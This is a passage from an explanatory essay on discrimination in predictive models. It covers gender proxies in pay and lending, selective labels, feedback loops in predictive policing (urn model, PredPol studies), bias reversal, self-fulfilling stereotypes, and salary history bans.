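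In effect, the model is estimating how likely each employee is to be a woman. Of the 70 people with a spell, 60 are women, or about 86%, so the model takes 86% of the 15-point penalty off 100. With more proxies the estimate gets better. Suppose the records contain further features like the spell, each of which applies to 60% of women and 10% of men, and that among people of the same gender these features are unrelated to one another. Most of the gap then comes back:

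| Number of proxies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average predictions | 0 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Real features overlap, so each new one usually adds less than this, but a lender or a large employer may have hundreds of them.

One could also delete the proxies. Removing the part-time spell does no harm here, because it has nothing to do with the quality of anyone's work. But years of experience may also differ between men and women, and an employer has good reason to want to know about experience. It is also hard to tell which features are proxies. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that when several features carry much the same information, training keeps whichever combination predicts best, so a feature's presence in the model does not show that it affects the outcome. Some proxies are included on purpose. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that a firm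 could use postcodes to discriminate against an ethnic group without recording ethnicity.

However, proxies are not harmful in themselves. Stucchio simulated students whose college grades did not depend on race once test scores were taken into account. He removed race from the data and added 28 features from which it could easily be inferred. The model gave those features almost no weight, because knowing a student's race would not have improved its predictions. In the pay example, the part-time spell affects predictions only because the label contains a gender gap for the model to fit.

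### When leaving gender out does the damage

So far the discrimination has been in the label. Suppose instead that the firm measures each employee's true output and trains a model to predict it from managers' ratings. The managers rate men correctly but rate every woman 15 points below her true output, so a rating of 85 means an output of 85 for a man and 100 for a woman.

Without gender, the model has to make the same prediction for everyone with that rating. If half of them are women, it predicts 92.5, which is too low for the women and too high for the men. With gender, the model adds 15 to each woman's rating and predicts everyone correctly. This coefficient of plus 15 cancels the discrimination in the ratings, whereas in the original pay example, giving the model access to gender produced a coefficient of minus 15, which reproduced the discrimination.

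Stucchio made this argument with a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. He generated data on imaginary students, each with an ability that was not one of the model's features. Each student had two test scores, which depended on ability and chance. He then deducted half a point from both scores of every Black student. The label was college performance, which depended on ability and chance but not on race.

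The regression gave the two tests coefficients of 0.345 and 0.335, and being Black a coefficient of +0.318. Taking half a point off both scores lowers a Black student's prediction by 0.34 (0.5 × 0.345 + 0.5 × 0.335), and the race coefficient restores nearly all of that. The model could not make this correction when Stucchio removed race, but it made part of it when he replaced race with three proxies. A model can therefore use proxies to correct for a bias as well as to reproduce one.

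The regression does not show why the correction is needed. Stucchio notes that he would have got the same result if the tests had been fair and Black students had done better at college than their scores implied for some other reason. The correction also does not always favour the disadvantaged group. He cites research on real students suggesting that an accurate correction would slightly raise predictions for women but substantially lower them for Black applicants. This would be a real correction only if college grades measure everyone fairly, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a hostile campus can depress grades. Stucchio ended up undecided, because including race could correct biased data but treating individuals differently because of their race seemed unfair to him.

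Kleinberg and colleagues describe a version in which the managers give every woman the lowest possible rating. The ratings then contain no information about which women will sell the most, though they remain useful for men. A model with access to gender would use the ratings for men and ignore them for women, while one without it would underestimate women's future sales.

They also tested the idea on data from a national survey that began with American eighth-graders in 1988. Using 4,274 white and 469 Black respondents who had gone on to a four-year college, they predicted college grades and simulated admissions. They kept the share of admitted students with a grade average below 2.75 at 14%. The admitted class was 7% Black when the model ignored race and 19% Black when it used race.

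School results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, so the race-blind model ranked Black applicants in the wrong order, rejecting some who would have done well and admitting others who would not. But better forecasts alone did not raise the share of Black students admitted. In the simulation, the college ranked Black and white applicants separately and chose how far down each list to go, which is a policy decision. The sample of Black students was also fairly small.

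### What excluding gender did to women borrowers

Lending is a good test of the argument because repayment is a matter of fact, not a manager's opinion. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulated lending decisions under three kinds of law. Singapore lets lenders collect gender and use it in their models. The European Union lets them collect it but not use it in models for individual decisions. The United States forbids both for loans other than mortgages. The data covered more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, a global lender, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*.

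Prohibiting a lender from using gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profits. In one simulation in Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, letting the lender use gender cut women's rejection rate by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged. A lender that had been rejecting 20% of women, for example, would instead reject 10 to 14%.

Women were better credit risks than otherwise similar men, but the data included fewer women, and men often looked stronger on other features, such as work experience. Training minimises total error, so the model mostly fitted the patterns among men. In Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, Kelley says a model without gender could not correctly tell some men and women apart. Removing gender also led the training procedure to drop other features that were useful only when combined with gender.

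Kelley and colleagues reduced the harm by rebalancing the training data so that men did not dominate it. Estimating each applicant's gender from other information reduced discrimination further, with almost no loss of accuracy. The best way to protect women might therefore be to have lenders estimate gender, even where they are banned from using it.

These were simulations, but an audit of real loans supports the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a major American online lender whose model excluded gender to comply with the law. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women, and including gender would have corrected this.

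Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, is wary of changing the law to let lenders use gender. In MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), he warned that this would let bad actors add race and gender to their models and discriminate "in a way that's very hard to police". He also worried about harm to nonbinary and trans people. His first objection is that regulators would struggle to tell honest lenders from the others, even if an honest lender could use gender to treat women better.

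### Is the label trustworthy?

Whether a model should have access to gender depends largely on whether its label is accurate for both men and women. If it is, and the bias is in the features, the model can use gender to correct the bias. If the label understates women's work, access to gender makes the model better at reproducing the understatement.

We can't tell which of these is true from the training data alone, because the payroll model's coefficient would also be minus 15 if women's work really were worth less. We need evidence from outside the payroll. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly used evidence from outside the cost data when they compared costs with blood tests.

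Even an accurate label may be unsuitable. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm whose customers buy more from white salespeople. A model trained on the firm's correct sales figures will favour white applicants because of the customers' prejudice. They regard this as unlawful discrimination, just as it would be if a manager made the same choice without a computer.

The example of the biased managers has a similar weakness. It treats sales as the true outcome, but the firm uses the model to decide who gets its most lucrative clients. If managers gave women less lucrative clients in earlier years, that will have lowered women's sales. A model with access to gender will then predict lower sales for women, and the firm will again give the best clients to men.

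## When decisions determine what is recorded next

An employer has performance records for the people it hired but never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that are recorded only for people who received a certain decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge who detains a defendant before trial likewise cannot learn whether the defendant would have turned up in court or committed another crime, the outcomes that risk scores for judges are supposed to predict. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in medical testing, lending, financial auditing and social media moderation.

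With selective labels, an underestimate of a group can last indefinitely, while an overestimate gets corrected. Suppose men and women would all produce 100, and a firm hires anyone it expects to produce at least 95. By chance, its first few records show men producing 110 and women 90. The firm hires men, sees them produce 100, and lowers its estimate of them. It hires no women, so it never sees anything that would raise its estimate of them.

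Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, worked out when this happens in a market without prejudice. In their model, firms hire one worker each, in turn, choosing whoever looks most productive. The firms share their records and estimate separately, for a majority and a minority group, how an applicant's characteristics relate to skill. The two groups are equally skilled. If each vacancy attracts one candidate from each group, firms eventually correct a mistakenly low estimate of the minority, because the majority candidate is occasionally so weak that a firm hires the minority candidate and learns from the result. If many majority candidates compete with a single minority candidate, at least one of them nearly always looks good enough, and there is a real chance that no firm hires from the minority again. The proof requires the number of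 majority candidates to exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of vacancies, which for 1,000 vacancies is about ten. A ten-to-one ratio is more typical of a building site than of an office, though Komiyama and Noda call the imbalance small.

Statisticians have standard methods for samples that do not resemble the population, such as giving extra weight to people who resemble those missing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that these methods often fail when decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, even if the records include everything the decision-maker saw. If a manager never hires anyone with a career break, for example, the firm has no such employee to give extra weight to. The problem is worse if the manager also relied on something unrecorded, such as an interview. In that case, *Identification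 and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible answers. To give a single answer, it has to assume that the recorded facts account for the selection and that everyone had some chance of being selected.

### Patrols and the urn

Police records are selective in a similar way, because officers find crime where they patrol. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that departments can send officers there, and what the officers find goes into the data for the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this loop with an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

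Ensign and colleagues imagine one officer who covers two areas, A and B, and an urn that holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning somebody draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. Otherwise the urn stays the same. The proportion of red balls is therefore both A's share of recorded crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. They assume that the officer finds crime at its true rate in each area, so any distortion in the records is not due to prejudice on patrol.

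Suppose first that the crime rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer's first discovery is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and A gets the next patrol with probability two thirds. The proportion of red eventually settles, but at a different value in each run, and every value between 0 and 100% is equally likely. A larger urn stays closer to where it began. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, the final proportion of red will almost certainly be between 50% and 70%, and on average it will be 60%. The final proportion is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. A department that inherits lopsided records can therefore patrol forever without discovering that the areas have the same crime rate, which it would have found out if it had chosen between A and B by tossing a coin.

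Now suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. For Ensign and colleagues, the goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which for A is 10/21, or 47.6%. If the urn is half red, both areas get equal numbers of visits, and 47.6% of the new balls are red, matching A's share of crime. But these new balls pull the proportion of red below half, so A gets fewer visits. Once the urn is 47.6% red, only 45.2% of new balls are red. The odds that the next new ball is red are always 10/11 of the odds of drawing red from the urn, so A's share keeps falling, and in the long run every patrol goes to B.

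The urn can take a very long time to approach this long-run result, however. If a large urn starts out half red, the number of records would have to grow more than ten-billion-fold before A's share fell to 10%, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills up. The process is much faster if the crime rates differ more or if old records expire, as they do in real systems that use only recent data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending all patrols to the first neighbourhood, although its proper share was 56.7%.

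### What residents' reports change

Departments also hear about crime from residents, who call wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose the department gives these reports a weight of 5% and the officer's own discoveries 95%, and that residents report crime at the same true rates of 10% and 11%. Let x be A's share of patrols. On an average day, A gains 0.95 × 0.10 × x balls from patrols and 0.05 × 0.10 from reports, or 0.095x + 0.005 in all. The same calculation for B gives 0.1045(1 − x) + 0.0055. The urn settles where A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones:

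x = (0.095x + 0.005) / (0.115 − 0.0095x)

This rearranges to 0.0095x² − 0.02x + 0.005 = 0. The equation has two solutions, 0.29 and 1.8, and only 0.29 can be a share of patrols. Area A ends up with 29% of patrols instead of 47.6%. Other weights give:

| Weight on residents' reports | 0 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's long-run share of patrols | 0 | 9.0% | 29.0% | 37.6% | 43.0% | 46.4% | 47.6% |

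Ensign and colleagues point out that reports cannot completely remove the distortion unless the department ignores what its officers find, but at a weight of 50% the remaining error is about one percentage point. For the two Oakland neighbourhoods, where the rates are further apart, the same formula gives the first 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that residents report the same share of crimes everywhere. People who distrust the police may not call them. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated crime in Bogotá's districts using each district's actual reporting rate. The software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the true level of crime.

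### Discarding what the patrols made likely

Ensign and colleagues also found a simple correction. When the officer discovers a crime, the department draws a second ball from the urn and adds the new record only if that ball is a different colour from the first. The more often an area is patrolled, the larger the share of its discoveries the department discards.

Suppose that over 1,000 days the officer spends 900 in A and 100 in B. At rates of 10% and 11%, she finds 90 crimes in A and 11 in B, so A appears to have about eight times as much crime. The correction discards 90% of the records from A, leaving 9, and 10% of those from B, leaving 9.9. The ratio is now 10 to 11, which matches the true rates. This works for any division of patrols. If x is A's share, the chance of adding a ball for A is x × 0.10 × (1 − x), and for B it is (1 − x) × 0.11 × x. The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so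 it cancels from the ratio. One could also keep every record and weight it in inverse proportion to how often the officer patrols the area, as survey researchers do when some people are more likely than others to be in the sample. This would waste less data, since the first method keeps only about 19 of the 101 records.

The correction changes only the data that go into the software, so a department could apply it without access to the program. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a commercial system used in Los Angeles and other American cities, running each one-year simulation 300 times. Without the correction, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right values. With it, they still fluctuated considerably, but around the right values.

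The method requires officers to discover crime at its true rate, so it does not correct for officers who stop people more readily in one area than in the other. It also requires each area to get some patrols. If B gets none, there are no records from B to reweight, just as a firm that hires no women has no records of women's performance to reweight. The department or the firm would have to collect the missing data deliberately.

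### Simulated patrols in Oakland

PredPol's forecasts use only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its method comes from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for that place for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the published algorithm to the Oakland police's records of drug crime. They chose drugs because people report their drug use in a national health survey, which allows a comparison independent of the police. By combining the survey with census-like data on who lived where, they estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city. But drug arrests were concentrated in two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents, which had about 200 times as many arrests as other areas.

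They then had the algorithm pick targets for every day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The simulated patrols added nothing to the records, so this first result involved no feedback. The twofold difference came entirely from the records the police already had.

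In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The simulation shows that the loop can operate in a real algorithm, but the loop's strength depends on the 20% increase, which Lum and Isaac chose for illustration and did not measure.

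Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit research organisation. She pointed out that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She also argued that the loop does not depend on the drug-use estimates, because extra discoveries in the targeted places would shift the forecasts even if the original records had been representative. This second argument is convincing. The claim that the original records were skewed still depends on the estimates, but a 200-fold difference leaves plenty of room for error in them.

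### A trial in Los Angeles

Nobody had used PredPol's forecasts for drug patrols in Oakland, so the study could not show what officers would do. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a field experiment. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days, and a crime analyst drew it on the others. The officers did not know which had drawn it. Two of the three researchers had founded PredPol, as the paper discloses. Independent studies were rare because, as The Markup (2021) reported, the companies had not published their raw data.

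The racial make-up of arrests across the three divisions was almost identical:

| Share of arrests | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White | 13.8% | 13.4% |

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.70). Inside the boxes, police made about twice as many arrests on days when the algorithm chose the locations as on days when analysts did (326 versus 169). The algorithm had picked places with more crime, and arrests per reported crime were about the same as in the analysts' boxes or lower.

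With more than 5,000 arrests under each kind of map, the trial would have detected a sizeable shift in the racial makeup of arrests across whole divisions. But the forecasts would have had their effect inside the boxes, where there were far fewer arrests. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests in boxes, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes (71 of 102) and 76% in the algorithm's (158 of 208). That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial could also have missed a real difference of that size.

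The comparison was also with human analysts, so an algorithm that unfairly directed officers to some groups would have passed the test if the analysts' maps already did the same. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased under both kinds of map. They had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest.

The trial also could not have detected a feedback loop. The department switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, and what officers recorded on an algorithm day was available to the analysts the next morning, so a loop would have distorted both maps and left little difference between them. To detect one, the department would have had to keep the two methods and their records separate for months and compare where the patrols ended up.

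Any feedback loop in the trial may have been weak, because the algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report themselves. In the urn model, this corresponds to a high weight on residents' reports. The trial and the Oakland study are therefore compatible, because PredPol may be fairly harmless with burglary reports and harmful with drug arrests. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their result might not hold for arrests or for crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

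### Faster and slower loops in Baltimore

A department that gives up predictive policing will often assign officers by an older method, hot spots policing, which uses a smoothed map of recent crimes. Semsar and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of Baltimore. They ran PredPol with a year of past data, and a hot-spot map with either a month or a year of data. Each ran for 300 days from 1 January 2019 under all eight combinations of 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and with or without residents' reports. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, two had a 75% chance, and so on. The next day's data included the detected crimes and, in the settings with residents' reports, the reported ones.

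On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police relative to crime in six of them. But its results tended to get worse as the simulation went on:

| Settings (out of 8) in which inequality grew | PredPol | Hot spots, one month | Hot spots, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
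| Between neighbourhoods, in police relative to crime | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, in average share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In six of the eight settings, inequality between neighbourhoods changed most slowly under the hot-spot map with a year of data. This may be because, as in the urn, a day's new discoveries make little difference to a large stock of records that all count equally, whereas PredPol gives recent crimes more weight. By the last day, the year-long hot-spot map was detecting the most crime in six settings. A city that tested these systems for a month might therefore choose PredPol and find after a year that the hot-spot map would have detected more crime.

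The direction of the bias also depended on which crimes were in the data. With data on aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but with data on all crimes they mostly drifted towards white ones. In several settings the racial gap shrank for a time because patrols had begun in one group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's. Semsar and colleagues suspect that the gap would have grown again in a longer run.

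These results are better evidence about the algorithms than about Baltimore. The simulation treats police records as a complete list of crimes, assumes the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood, and leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols, which would counteract the feedback loop. The eight settings also share most of their data, so six out of eight is weaker evidence than it would be if the settings were independent.

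### When a prejudiced manager makes the model favour women

Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that selective records can help rather than harm the group that the selector dislikes.

Suppose that among applicants with a certain CV, a third would produce 90, a third 100 and a third 110, and that this is equally true of men and women. The manager can tell at interview how much each applicant would produce, but nobody records what he learns. He hires men who would produce at least 100 but, because he is prejudiced, only women who would produce 110. The men he hires average 105 and the women 110. A model trained on the gender, CV and output of the people he hired therefore predicts 105 for a man with this CV and 110 for a woman. If the firm then hires by these predictions, it will favour women, although men and women with this CV are equally productive. Rambachan and Roth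 call this bias reversal. The model favours a group more when the manager was more prejudiced against it.

Rambachan and Roth's result depends on three features of this example: the manager holds women to a higher standard, he uses information missing from the records, and his choices determine whose output anyone sees. If the interview notes were in the data, the model could compare men and women who did equally well at interview, and the effect would vanish. The result also requires the firm to measure output honestly and to have plenty of records, including some for women.

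The model inherits the manager's prejudice instead if the firm changes what it predicts:

| What the model predicts | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Output, using only people who were hired | 105 | 110 |
| Whether the manager would hire the applicant | 67% | 33% |
| Output, counting everyone he rejected as 0 | 70 | 37 |

The bias is reversed in the first row and reproduced in the other two. The model also reproduces the manager's prejudice if he understates the output of the women he hires, because this introduces label bias.

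The last row of the table also explains what happens in the urn model. The department discovers no crime in an area it doesn't patrol, so it treats the area as if it had none, just as the firm in that row treats rejected applicants as if they would have produced nothing. If the department had recorded crimes per visit, it would have learned the true rates of 10% and 11%. Ensign and colleagues' correction does much the same thing by adjusting for the number of visits.

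Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on records of more than 350,000 searches under New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and sometimes searched people on the street. Prejudiced officers search Black people on weaker grounds, so those searches turn up contraband less often, and a model trained on the results should rate Black people as lower risks. The researchers simulated different levels of prejudice by deleting some of the searches, using a stricter or looser standard for each race. They also hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As the simulated prejudice increased, the model placed fewer Black people in the riskier half of its predictions. When it instead predicted whether officers would search someone, it placed more Black people in that half. The result would not hold if officers planted evidence or ignored it.

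Leaving gender or race out of the model can prevent the reversal. The omission makes no difference if other features predict the missing attribute perfectly, but if they predict it only partly, the effect can go in either direction.

The model in the example favours women, but it is less accurate about them than about men. The average applicant with this CV would produce 100, so the model overestimates men by 5 and women by 10. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds that a firm whose managers were only mildly prejudiced does better with a model of past hires' performance than with one that imitates the managers. Beyond a certain level of prejudice, the firm does better with the model that imitates them.

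A reversed bias should be easier to correct than one that keeps women out. Once the firm hires women on the model's advice, it will see them produce 100 on average instead of 110, and the next model can take that into account. If a manager were so prejudiced that he hired no women, the firm would have no data on how much they produce.

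## When predictions change the people they describe

In the urn model, patrols distorted the records of crime but did not change the amount of crime, so a department could recover the true rates by reweighting its records. Reweighting doesn't help with individual feedback, in which decisions change the people themselves. If employers expect little of a group, its members may train less or work less. The prediction is then self-fulfilling, meaning it comes true because people act on it.

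### Two beliefs that both come true

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed that predictions can change the people they describe even when groups start out identical. In their model, workers decide whether to train for a better job. Employers cannot observe who has trained and see only each worker's test result and group. They dislike neither group and pay everyone in the same job the same wage.

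A small case with invented numbers shows how it works. Workers who train become qualified for promotion and pass the test 80% of the time, while unqualified workers pass 30% of the time. Employers promote only people who are more likely to be qualified than not. A tenth of workers can train at no cost, and the rest face costs spread evenly from zero to the full value of a promotion. Now compare two beliefs that employers might hold about a group of 1,000 workers:

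| | Belief: 10% are qualified | Belief: 55% are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified workers expected to pass | 80 | 440 |
| Unqualified workers expected to pass | 270 | 135 |
| Chance that someone who passes is qualified | 23% | 77% |
| Whom employers promote | Nobody | Everyone who passes |
| How much training raises the chance of promotion | 0 points | 50 points |
| Workers who train | 100 | 550 |

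If employers believe that 10% of the group are qualified, even a worker who passes the test has only a 23% chance of being qualified, so they promote nobody. Workers who foresee this have no reason to pay for training. Only the 100 who can train for free do, so 10% of the group end up qualified, as employers believed.

If employers believe that 55% are qualified, they promote those who pass. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 30% to 80%, so it is worth half as much as a promotion. Half of the 900 workers with training costs find it worthwhile. Together with the 100 who train for free, that makes 550 qualified workers, or 55%, so this belief comes true as well.

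Employers can therefore hold the first belief about one group and the second about another, and their records will confirm both. They will promote 57.5% of one group and none of the other, although the groups have the same abilities and face the same costs. A model trained on those records would make no statistical error, but a person who concluded from them that one group is naturally less capable would be wrong.

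Which belief takes hold depends on where employers start. A pass is enough for promotion once employers believe that more than 3 in 11 of the group, or 27%, are qualified. From any belief below that line, the group ends up at 10%. From a belief a little above it, the group ends up at 55%. (Above 78%, employers would promote even those who fail, and nobody would pay to train.)

Employers' low expectations of workers hurt employers too, since they end up with fewer qualified people to promote. But Coate and Loury point out that no single employer can fix this. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one firm's generous promotion policy hardly affects that decision.

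### Whether a quota breaks the pattern

Coate and Loury also studied what happens if a government requires employers to promote the same share of both groups. They found that this may or may not end the bad outcome, even though the groups start out identical.

A temporary quota can work when the distrusted group is small. Suppose the group is a tenth of the workforce, and the most profitable way for employers to comply is to promote more of the minority rather than fewer of the majority. They need to promote 57.5% of the minority but expect only 35% to pass, so they promote everyone who passes and about a third of those who fail. Training now raises a minority worker's chance of promotion by 33 points, from 54% to 87%, and 39% of the group train. That is above the 27% needed for employers to promote minority workers who pass even without a quota. The government could lift the quota after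 one round, and the share who train would still rise to 55%. This possibility is the main attraction of requiring parity only temporarily.

If the test becomes more accurate, so that 90% of qualified workers and 15% of unqualified workers pass, majority workers gain more from training and 77.5% of them become qualified. Employers promote 73% of all majority workers. To match that rate, they have to promote many minority workers who fail the test, so a minority worker can expect to do quite well without training. The qualified share of the minority rises from 10% to only 46%, and employers still believe, correctly, that the minority is less qualified. Coate and Loury call this outcome patronising.

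With these numbers, removing the quota would complete the improvement, because employers would then promote only those who pass, giving the minority a better reason to train. Coate and Loury also describe conditions under which removing the quota returns the minority to where it began, and others under which the quota leaves fewer of the minority qualified than before. As a rough guide, they expect quotas to work if the test is a poor indicator of who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the most favorable conditions.

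They generally prefer paying a bonus to each disadvantaged worker who is promoted. A bonus makes training more attractive whatever standard employers apply, whereas a subsidy to employers leads them to lower the standard. However, when employers promote nobody from the group, as in the first column of the table, a bonus is useless because no worker expects to collect it, though a quota can still work.

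*Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) tested the theory in a laboratory. The good outcome of a quota was easy to reproduce, but the patronising one was hard to reproduce because participants invested in qualifications more often than the theory predicts. This is mildly encouraging for quotas, though deciding whether to invest in a short experiment is not much like deciding whether to spend years at college.

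### Cashiers and their managers

In Coate and Loury's model, workers respond to low expectations by not training, a response that takes years. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) found a response that varied from day to day in workers whose skills had not changed.

They studied newly hired cashiers on six-month contracts in 34 shops of a French supermarket chain. Their main sample covers 204 cashiers and 4,371 scheduled working days. A computer program set the shifts, and new cashiers could not state preferences, so each worked under different managers more or less by chance. French law forbids asking about ethnicity, so the researchers used names to identify minority workers. About 28% of the cashiers had North African or sub-Saharan African names.

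The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person sorts words when, for example, North African names share a key with "incompetent" instead of "reliable". By the usual thresholds, 66% of the managers showed moderate to severe bias against minorities. The researchers then compared the change in minority cashiers' work under more biased managers with the change in other cashiers' work. A manager who was bad at the job would affect both groups, so this comparison controls for general incompetence.

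| | Average for all new cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers of a manager one standard deviation more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of days | Up 1 percentage point |
| Time at work, when present | About as scheduled | Down 3.3 minutes |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | Down 0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | Up 1.2 |

The effect on scanning is only about 1.5%, but the effect on absence is large. A new cashier could lose her job if she was absent more than three times. The chain paid by time worked, and Glover and colleagues estimate that managers' bias cost minority cashiers 2.5% of their pay.

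Glover and colleagues think the biased managers mostly kept their distance from minority cashiers. The managers do not seem to have been unkind. In a later telephone survey, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tills, and these managers were less likely to assign them to cleaning, the least popular task. Cashiers scanned 1.5 more items a minute under managers they later remembered, and minority cashiers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to remember biased managers. This explanation is less certain than the main result because that difference is small and only half of the cashiers answered the survey.

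Over the whole period, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well, but on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the chain had been holding minority applicants to a higher standard because it expected them to perform worse, and that this expectation came from performance its own managers had depressed. An executive who compared only the overall averages would probably conclude that the chain was hiring fairly. The exact size of the 9% difference is doubtful because few managers were unbiased, which left only about 300 working days to measure it.

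Although the tills recorded every scan correctly, a model trained on those records would still attribute to the cashier some slowness that depended on her manager.

### Pay that follows people from job to job

Even without using a model, an employer can perpetuate a pay gap by basing offers on applicants' previous pay. The education office of Fresno County in California used to set a new employee's salary by adding 5% to their previous salary and finding the matching step on its pay scale. Aileen Rizo, a mathematics consultant hired in 2009, discovered that male colleagues earned more for the same work, and sued. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 permits unequal pay for equal work if the difference is due to a "factor other than sex". In *Rizo v. Yovino* (2020), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that previous pay is not such a factor, since it may itself reflect sex discrimination.

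The county's rule treated men and women identically. In the pay example, a man would get 105 and a woman 89.25 under this rule. She would still earn 85% of what he does, but the gap would grow from 15 to 15.75.

Tunc (2025), in *The Effect of Salary History Bans on Labor Market Reattachment*, counted 22 American states and 24 local jurisdictions that barred employers from asking about previous pay as of May 2025. These laws generally let applicants volunteer this information.

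Good evidence shows that recruiters use salary history when deciding what to offer. In *Salary History and Employer Demand*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2025) had hundreds of recruiters assess more than 2,000 job applications, randomly varying whether the application asked about pay and what the candidate disclosed. Each extra dollar of past pay raised the offer by a similar amount for men and women. As with the county's rule, treating men and women the same when their past pay is unequal carries the inequality into new offers.

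Hiding the figure can also change whom employers consider. SBS describes an experiment in an online job marketplace in which half the employers could not see applicants' past pay. These employers looked at more applications, asked more questions and invited more people to interview than the other half did. The people they hired had earned less in the past, on average, and negotiated better deals.

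Studies of the bans disagree. *Information and the Persistence of the Gender Wage Gap* (Hansen and McNichols, 2020) found that women's earnings relative to men's rose by 1% in states with the first statewide bans. If women had been earning 82 cents to a man's dollar, that would bring them to about 82.8 cents. The gain is small partly because a ban can help only people who change jobs, and recent job changers accounted for most of it. The trade publication HR Dive reports a more favourable figure from a 2024 study, in which newly hired women received pay rises 7.8% greater in places with a ban than in places without one.

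By contrast, Jesse Davis, a finance professor quoted by the Kenan Institute (2021), said that he and his colleagues found that employers made more cautious offers. Pay for new hires fell and the gap between men and women barely changed, so a ban like that would hurt both sexes and achieve very little.

The most worrying estimates are Tunc's, for people who had lost their jobs. After the bans, the women took 37.6% longer to find work, or nearly seven weeks, while the change for men was not statistically significant. Women's weekly earnings fell by 14.5% in relative terms, men's may have risen, and the gender earnings gap widened by 12.8%.

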